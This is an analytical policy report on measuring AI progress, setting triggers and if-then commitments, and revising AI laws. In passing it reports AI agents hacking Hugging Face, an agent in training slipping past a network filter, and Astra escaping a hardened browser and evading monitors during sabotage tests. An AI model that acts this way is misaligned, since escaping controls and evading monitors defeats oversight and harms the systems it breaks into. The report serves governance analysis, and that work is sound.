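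| Data window | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 7 months | about 3-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold |

An average doubling time over a long window hides any change of pace. If a time horizon doubled every eight months for four years and then every four months for two years, it would double 12 times in 72 months, for an average of six months, although it never grew at that pace. Fist and colleagues cite *Time Horizon 1.1* for a doubling time of roughly seven months, but a reader could cite the same publication for a pace more than twice as fast.

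A trend fitted to a short, recent window better reflects the current pace but depends on fewer models. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its test suite for *Time Horizon 1.1*, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the estimates for the much older GPT-4 models fell. Both revisions make the trend steeper, even though the models were the same.

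Increasing task length by the same multiple may not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale rather than from faster improvement in AI.

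The essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* agrees that growth has accelerated but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the fast pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Companies could increase spending on this method quickly while it used little of their computing power, but they can't keep up that rate once it uses a sizable share. For now, planners would benefit from testing their plans against doubling times of four and seven months, with 89 days as a stress case.

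### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. It estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness a for each benchmark, so that the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

matches the observed scores as closely as possible. Models do not all have to take the same tests. If model A took an easy and a medium benchmark, and model B took the medium and a hard one, the shared test links their abilities. Epoch can therefore extend the scale with harder benchmarks as the old ones wear out. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

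Epoch estimates that the frontier has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The periods and versions differ, so the gap is weak evidence of acceleration. Ramez Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months. That agrees with METR's recent figures, which is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because the rule was derived from METR's measurements.

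### How fast progress wears out the tests

A benchmark gives little information once models get almost everything right. In Epoch's formula, raising a(C − D) from 0 to 1 raises the expected score from 50% to 73%. Raising it from 3 to 4, the same gain in ability, raises the score only from 95% to 98%, and a few faulty questions could hide that difference.

Sarma and colleagues describe how this happened to MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts. Harder tests since then have not lasted longer. On the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch corrected the problem set during that period, but then declared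 the tier saturated.

METR has the same difficulty with long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her prediction was much too low, but the measurement was too imprecise to show by how much.

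An interval that wide makes it almost impossible to infer the pace from a few recent models. GPT-5 came out six months before Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every 3.4 months between the two releases. If it was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was more than ten months, and if it was 66 hours, the doubling time was six weeks. Trends with doubling times of four and seven months would take nearly three years to differ by the same factor as the two ends of the interval. A government that wants earlier warning should pay for more long tasks, because testing more often with the same tasks would hardly help.

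The results also become more sensitive to technical choices as a task suite saturates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical error lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

Long tasks are expensive to write, and models are easiest to train on work that a computer can mark. METR's November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An index built on automatically marked tests can rise steadily while models' judgement lags.

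### How much AI research AI does

The share of AI research that AI does is an important early indicator of a possible intelligence explosion. Nearly all the figures come from the developers. In September 2026, Anthropic said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.

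OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave more detail in November. From March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four to eight hours of work. In one breakdown, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Staff may have changed what they delegated as the models improved, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

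Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% time horizon that rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2.4 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 17 minutes, because the curve has become flatter. These are rough estimates, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of task lengths in the data. Still, a manager who needs work they can use unchecked would see little change, while one who can easily discard failures would see rapid progress.

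Naam considers AI agents' low reliability strong evidence against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He puts their 80% horizon on real internal work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from capability indices are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert might need only a tenth of the time. Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do unaided inside a company. But an unreliable agent may still speed up research if its mistakes are easy to spot.

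The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

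Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Those differences are large for a planner. If time horizons had been doubling every four months and kept moving with the index, a factor of 1.1 would mean growth of about 10-fold in a year, 1.9 about 50-fold, and 2.9 more than 400-fold.

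There are also reasons to doubt that the whole field has accelerated. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Fist and colleagues observed in August that Epoch's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. The newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, replies that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are counted. If so, public measures would show it months late.

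Employees' impressions of how much AI raises their productivity are a poor substitute for measurement. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR regarded this as very weak evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. In a METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

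No independent organisation regularly publishes data on the automation of AI research. METR's assessment covers one company at one point in time, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding is strong enough to justify seriously planning for faster progress, but it doesn't establish how fast AI is advancing across all frontier companies.

### Revenue and other real-world effects

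Customers' spending is harder to fake than a test score. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at an annualised eightfold rate.

Such figures can rise even if no company's growth speeds up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. Suppose one firm has revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts at 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither firm's growth rate has changed. Analysts should therefore follow each company separately.

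Productivity statistics come later still. Sarma and colleagues found no visible effect of AI on aggregate productivity figures in early 2026. AI may be spreading slowly, or firms may still be reorganising their work before the gains appear, and the statistics cannot yet distinguish between these explanations. Employment data and surveys of adoption may help with narrower questions.

### Matching indicators to disputes

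Officials can choose indicators more easily if they know which disagreement each one might settle. Sarma and colleagues provide a table that matches indicators to disagreements in five areas. Its account of early 2026 is out of date, so the last column here gives more recent evidence.

| Area | What to monitor | Dispute it bears on | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Tests that reward generalisation over memory | Can current methods produce genuine reasoning? | Very hard mathematics tests are saturated, but judgement lags |
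| Research automation | Share of AI research tasks automated and AI's contribution to new ideas | Will AI speed up its own development? | One company has probably accelerated |
| Economic value | Productivity and depth of adoption | How long does diffusion take? | Revenue is rising fast, but wider effects are unclear |
| Investment in computing power | Cost of training runs and the gains from larger ones | Do larger models bring diminishing returns? | METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next year, but had little confidence in this |
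| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | Can models carry out dangerous operations as well as describe them? | An OpenAI model has hacked other companies' systems |

The table is most helpful when indicators disagree. If research automation rises while capability stays on its old trend, AI may be replacing human effort without speeding up progress. Sarma and colleagues warn that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace, as each improvement becomes harder to find. By OpenAI's count, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose 62% to $2,400 between September and October, but that measures how much AI the company uses rather than what it discovers.

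### Who can see the data

Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s. If a report takes two months to publish and is replaced a year later, its evidence is on average eight months old while in use. With a four-month doubling time, AI would improve fourfold in those eight months. They recommend monitoring several imperfect indicators continuously, more as financial analysts do. Even METR needs one to two weeks for an evaluation and may publish the result long after starting, and its May list had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

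Frontier developers have the earliest evidence, because they can test unreleased models and record how their researchers use them. METR sees some of this evidence by agreement with them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in the first half of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, also evaluate advanced models. Fist and colleagues mention a US programme that gives the government access to new models 30 days early. Such tests can reveal a dangerous ability before release, but they can't show how much AI contributed to building the model.

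The public depends on what companies choose to disclose about their internal data. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but gave readers little idea how close the company was to that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have passed the company's early warning threshold.

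Fist and colleagues want companies to publish information about trends in research automation and Congress to require them to be transparent about how they manage its risks. OpenAI also says that developers should have to track and report signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Sarma and colleagues recommend standard measures, possibly shared through a trusted consortium, because a company that reports alone may face pressure from competitors and regulators. Common definitions would help most. Anthropic counts the work that Claude leads and OpenAI counts the tasks that agents finish, so their figures don't show which company has automated more.

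Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's assessment. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a good reason to keep research methods secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold a growth rate and its margin of error. Companies could publish both figures every quarter and show the underlying evidence to government evaluators in confidence.

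### Which indicators can support a decision now

Evidence of a dangerous capability can support immediate action on security. If a model has broken into a well-defended system in a test, officials need to check that the test resembled real conditions, but they can strengthen similar systems without knowing the doubling time.

Time horizons and the Epoch index are good enough to set the range of paces that a plan should withstand. They also justify starting work that takes more than a year, because even if time horizons double only every seven months, there will be large changes before the work is finished. Neither measure is precise enough for a decision that depends on whether the horizon is 20 hours or 40. Data on computing power can support plans for electricity supply, provided that officials also prepare for a fall in investment.

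The evidence on research automation justifies demanding better access and preparing for faster progress, but it depends too heavily on company data to justify an expensive, hard-to-reverse measure by itself.

A department can produce a better indicator than any of these for its own staffing and purchasing. The benefits ministry could give each new model the same 200 past claims, kept secret from developers, and have caseworkers mark the answers. If the model got 80% right, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points. The ministry could repeat the test every month, replacing some of the claims as rules changed, to learn how well AI handles its work before deciding whether to renew its fixed-term contracts.

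## Triggers for action and laws built to be revised

The benefits ministry's monthly test on 200 past claims will change little unless someone has decided beforehand what to do about the results. A trigger is a stated value of an indicator at which an action or a review is due. For example, the ministry could decide that if an AI system gets at least 95% of the test claims right two months running, the head of staffing will let the fixed-term contracts expire unless the minister publishes, within 30 days, reasons for keeping them.

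A complete trigger specifies the indicator, the threshold, who measures it, what action follows, and who may override it. The ministry's version also requires two good results, which guards against luck but adds a month's delay. A system with a true accuracy of 92% would reach 95% on a single test about 7% of the time, but would do so twice in a row only about 0.5% of the time, provided each test used new claims.

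Leaving out part of a trigger causes problems later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revisit their assumptions once AI systems have substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. But they don't define automated research or name anyone to measure it, so nobody can tell from the developers' published figures how close AI is to this trigger.

### Automatic triggers, reviews and if-then commitments

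An automatic trigger changes a policy without a new decision. For example, some American unemployment benefits last longer once unemployment passes a set rate. An automatic trigger is quick and hard to ignore, but it takes effect even if the measurement behind it is wrong. A trigger for review only obliges officials to reconsider a policy, so they can use their judgement but may also do nothing.

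AI developers mostly use if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay deployment or development if those safeguards are not ready. The commitment therefore slows only a developer whose safeguards are late. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

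*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six AI capabilities that might be worth preparing for. Its main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could offer such a model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting this advice, and would have to store the model's weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

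People who disagree about the pace of AI can accept the same commitment to add safeguards once a model reaches a given capability. Those who expect that capability soon will expect to need the safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away will expect to pay for little more than testing. A developer that predicts the capability in two years knows when its security team has to be ready.

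Measuring the capability is harder. The most informative experiment would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build a weapon, but that would be unacceptable. Researchers can instead set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or let novices consult a human expert and study which steps they needed help with. Most tests ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering questions is much easier than guiding a real project, so a poor score is reassuring, but a model could score well without being dangerous. A model may also do better with different prompts or tools than it did in the test. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards when tests indicate that the capability is fairly near.

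### How early a trigger has to go off

The size of the buffer depends on how long it takes to measure the capability and respond. If measurement takes m months, the response takes r months and the capability doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^((m + r)/T) in between. The trigger therefore has to be at

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^((m + r)/T)

Suppose measurement takes three months and the response takes six. The last column applies the formula to a safety rule that fails once AI's time horizon reaches 160 hours.

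| Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Trigger as a share of the danger level | Trigger for a 160-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4-fold | 41% | 66 hours |
| 4 months | 4.8-fold | 21% | 34 hours |
| 89 days | 8.4-fold | 12% | 19 hours |

If officials assume a doubling time of seven months and the true figure is four, AI reaches a time horizon of 160 hours about five months after passing their trigger, and about 310 hours by the time the response is ready. If they assume four months and the true figure is seven, the response is ready almost seven months early. For a cheap response, such as hiring a few more testers, acting too early is clearly the better mistake. For a ban or a large building programme, officials would have to weigh the harm from acting early against the harm from acting late.

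Infrequent tests mean the trigger must be set lower. If officials test only twice a year, AI may pass the trigger the day after a test, which adds as much as six months to the delay. With a four-month doubling time, the trigger would then have to be at about 7% of the danger level, or 12 hours. If officials have already drafted the orders and agreed the contracts, and can respond in three months instead of six, they can wait until AI reaches 35% of the danger level.

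Delays inside a company can be much shorter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls under which the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Capability hardly grows in that time, but an agent breaking into a computer network can do a lot of damage in an hour.

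The formula works only for something that grows steadily and that officials can measure reliably. It does not work for an all-or-nothing ability, such as building a working attack on a well-protected browser. A trigger for that kind of ability has to rely on an easier skill that models are likely to acquire earlier.

Some triggers are defined in a way that makes them late. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level of self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. If "several" means four, the company will have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the condition is met. OpenAI recognises this as a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, an AI research scientist that outperforms people.

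### OpenAI's Critical threshold and Astra

OpenAI's framework had its most serious test in August 2026. It sets two levels for dangerous capabilities. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. An internal safety group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

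For a Critical model, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical newsletter post, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements but let other work continue. Acting on this possibility gave OpenAI more time than waiting for proof would have.

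Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI was still revising its rules for Critical models when it probably already had a model in that category.

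More tests removed the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, described how the model had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the computer. OpenAI declared Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, but initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

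The new security requirements delayed OpenAI's research, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The threshold was only one cause of the response. OpenAI connects the two-week pause to a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and the threshold might have changed less without that incident.

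OpenAI itself also measured the model, judged the safeguards and decided to release it. To its credit, it published evidence that weakened its case for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. Those monitors were among the safeguards OpenAI relied on, so an outside judge might have asked for more evidence before release.

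OpenAI paused again within three weeks, this time in response to an incident rather than a capability threshold. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. Companies need both kinds of trigger, because a capability test shows what a model could do and an incident shows that the safeguards have failed.

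### Anthropic's pause pledge

The Carnegie Endowment paper describes a stronger promise in Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy. The company set capability levels that would each require stricter safeguards, and agreed to pause deployment and development when necessary to meet those requirements. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

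There is a reasonable argument for the change. If one careful company stops and its competitors continue, less careful companies will build the most advanced models. But the leading developers are usually close together, so a promise that applies only to a company with a clear lead may rarely apply.

OpenAI's 2025 framework deals with the same problem more narrowly. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the competitor and announce the change, which at least lets outsiders see when the company uses the exception.

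Anthropic has still paused some work since the pledge ended. In August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Companies can evidently slow down without a binding promise when they are worried enough. This is hard for governments to plan around because they cannot know in advance when a company will be that worried, and a company can rewrite a voluntary threshold at any time.

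### Whether milestones change policy

Sarma and colleagues are sceptical of "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations, exhausted tests meant to last for years and gained users at record speed, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts dispute a threshold's significance when AI reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They prefer to use indicators to structure a continuing assessment, and the triggers they propose lead only to a review.

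The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone had promised to act at those milestones. A ministry that had not decided how to respond to a good examination result had no policy to carry out. The newsletter Transformer describes a proposal to decide beforehand, using a blueprint that matches possible capabilities and harms to candidate responses. OpenAI's response to Astra is some evidence that this helps. The company had linked a capability to an action years earlier, and it changed its conduct within a day of concluding that the model might have that capability.

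*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if models appeared to deceive people or feign good behaviour. Models have since done these things or come close, and the post argues that developers should now act as if they had made the promise. The example shows how easily people get used to a warning sign after it appears. It could also show that the 2020 trigger would have been a poor one, since models with these faults have been widely used without a catastrophe. Both readings support recording the reason for each trigger, so that people can later judge whether it still applies.

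An automatic trigger makes most sense when the measurement is reliable and the action is easy to reverse. Extra monitoring of a model that passes a hacking test is a good candidate. For a ban on a whole class of models, a mandatory review with a short deadline is safer than an automatic trigger.

### Four ways to make a law revisable

Laws are easier to enforce than company commitments but harder to change. Legislators have several ways to make a law easier to revise.

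| Tool | How the rule changes | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The legislature lets the executive change specified details | The details may not be what needs changing |
| Review date | Officials must report by a set date, and legislators decide | Legislators may ignore the report |
| Sunset clause | The law expires unless legislators renew it | A useful law may lapse |
| Code of practice | Regulators, experts and companies update detailed guidance | Companies may weaken their own rules |

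Sunset clauses force legislators to decide whether to renew a law, which seems useful when technology changes quickly, but their decision may have little to do with the law's merits. An American law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, during a dispute over the federal budget. Losing such a law during a cyber emergency would do more harm than keeping one that is slightly out of date. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting the old law continue for a few months while they debate its replacement.

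### The EU AI Act from 2021 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act combines delegated acts, reviews and a code of practice. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal would have regulated particular uses of AI, banning a few and placing strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because their developers cannot foresee every use.

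ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the EU's AI Act. They added duties for general-purpose models and reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. The slow process happened to help, because an Act passed within a year of its proposal would have lacked these duties. The Commission could not have added them later by delegated act, because it can use such acts to change only the points that the law lists.

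The Act's clearest trigger is the amount of computation used to train a model. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model could pose risks to the EU as a whole. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may decide that a model below the threshold could pose the same kind of risks. The trigger therefore has all five parts, although the developer measures the computation.

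The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which is much faster than passing a new law. As algorithms improve, smaller training runs produce equally capable models, which is a reason to lower the threshold. As the largest runs grow, more models exceed it, and regulators with limited staff may want to raise it. The European Parliament and the member governments have three months to object to a change, and can extend this by another three. If capability doubles every four months, it could grow almost threefold in those six months, and drafting the change takes additional time.

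Other revisions follow a schedule. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk and banned uses. It can add a high-risk use by delegated act within the areas the law already covers, but a new ban needs new legislation. Wider evaluations are due from 2028. A code of practice sets out the details for general-purpose models, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. The code was due by 2 May 2025 but appeared only on 10 July, three weeks before the duties for these models began.

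The main duties for high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The technical standards for compliance were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The law moves the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. From 2 December 2026, it also bans using AI to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

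Supporters can call this adaptation, since a company cannot sensibly comply with requirements that nobody has spelled out. The EU also kept the duties for general-purpose models that had begun in 2025, and the new bans respond to a harm that AI was already causing. But the EU postponed the high-risk duties because preparations were behind schedule and businesses wanted relief from the cost, not because it had learned that the systems were safer than expected. In the 16 months added to the first deadline, AI capability would grow about fivefold if it doubled every seven months and 16-fold if it doubled every four.

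On balance, the delay was a retreat caused by poor preparation, while the new bans were an adaptation. The delay required another law and did not use the Act's own revision powers. A better design would have specified in 2024 what would happen if the standards were late. For example, a few basic duties, such as keeping records and letting people appeal to a human, could have applied on time while the technical requirements were postponed.

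The Commission's proposal contained a trigger: the high-risk duties would have begun a set number of months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Legislators chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. But if the standards are still unfinished in late 2027, the EU will face the same choice again.

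### California and New York

California passed a much narrower law in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. From 2027, a state department will recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

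California's computation threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 about two years later. The law could then miss models as capable as those it was written for, unless the legislature acted on the department's advice.

The state's approach avoids one problem of fixed rules, because each company can update its own framework as AI improves. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) explains how its safety practices fit California's law and the EU code of practice. A voluntary if-then commitment can thus become a legal duty. In February 2026 the watchdog group Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the California law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level in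 cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). Because outside groups can use a company's published promises against it, companies have a reason to promise less or to use vaguer words.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states' laws cover models that a company uses only internally, but Fist and colleagues point out that neither requires disclosures specific to automated AI research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the internet and hacked other companies.

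Members of Congress have proposed bills to close some of these gaps. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, developers would send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal models and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI development. This trigger addresses the right danger, but each company would decide for itself how much acceleration counts as "materially." A numerical example in official guidance would make the requirement easier to enforce.

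### Pacing as a conditional policy

Governments could also tie pacing, the deliberate slowing or redirecting of AI development, to a trigger. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers wrote a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They did not ask for an immediate halt. According to Fist and colleagues' summary, the employees believe that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should have the option of pacing. Fist and colleagues found some empirical support for the first claim and considered the other two plausible but hard to measure.

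In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators would provide measurements by people who do not work for the developer, which the Astra decision lacked. Their presence would not settle who may order a company to slow down, or when.

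In a more detailed design from the Institute for Progress, governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff away from that research. Those resources could instead be used to spread existing AI more widely, or to make further automation and society safer. Progress might still be much faster than today, but the aim would be to avoid, for instance, a leap in hacking ability every week or day.

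Like Karnofsky's commitments, this design is politically attractive because people who doubt that research automation will go so far can accept a threshold they expect nobody to reach. Fist and colleagues also fear that a government without a plan would react to a crisis with something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. But they leave the hardest questions open, including which research to cover and how much time governments would have to decide.

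They also oppose a legal requirement to publish data on how far companies have automated their research. But a threshold for research automation is useless if a company can keep those figures to itself. Requiring companies to report them confidentially to the government would solve this problem without revealing research secrets to competitors.

The White House has so far refused to slow AI down. Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) reported the president's response to calls for restrictions. At the end of September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force. Audits could still produce evidence that a later policy to pace AI development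 would need, but no American authority has committed to acting on that evidence.

Even a willing government would need to know whether other countries were keeping to an agreement. The two-part design makes this especially hard because inspectors would have to tell whether a company's chips were being used for dangerous research or for serving customers and studying safety, preferably without seeing trade secrets. Under a complete halt, they would only have to establish that large groups of chips were idle.

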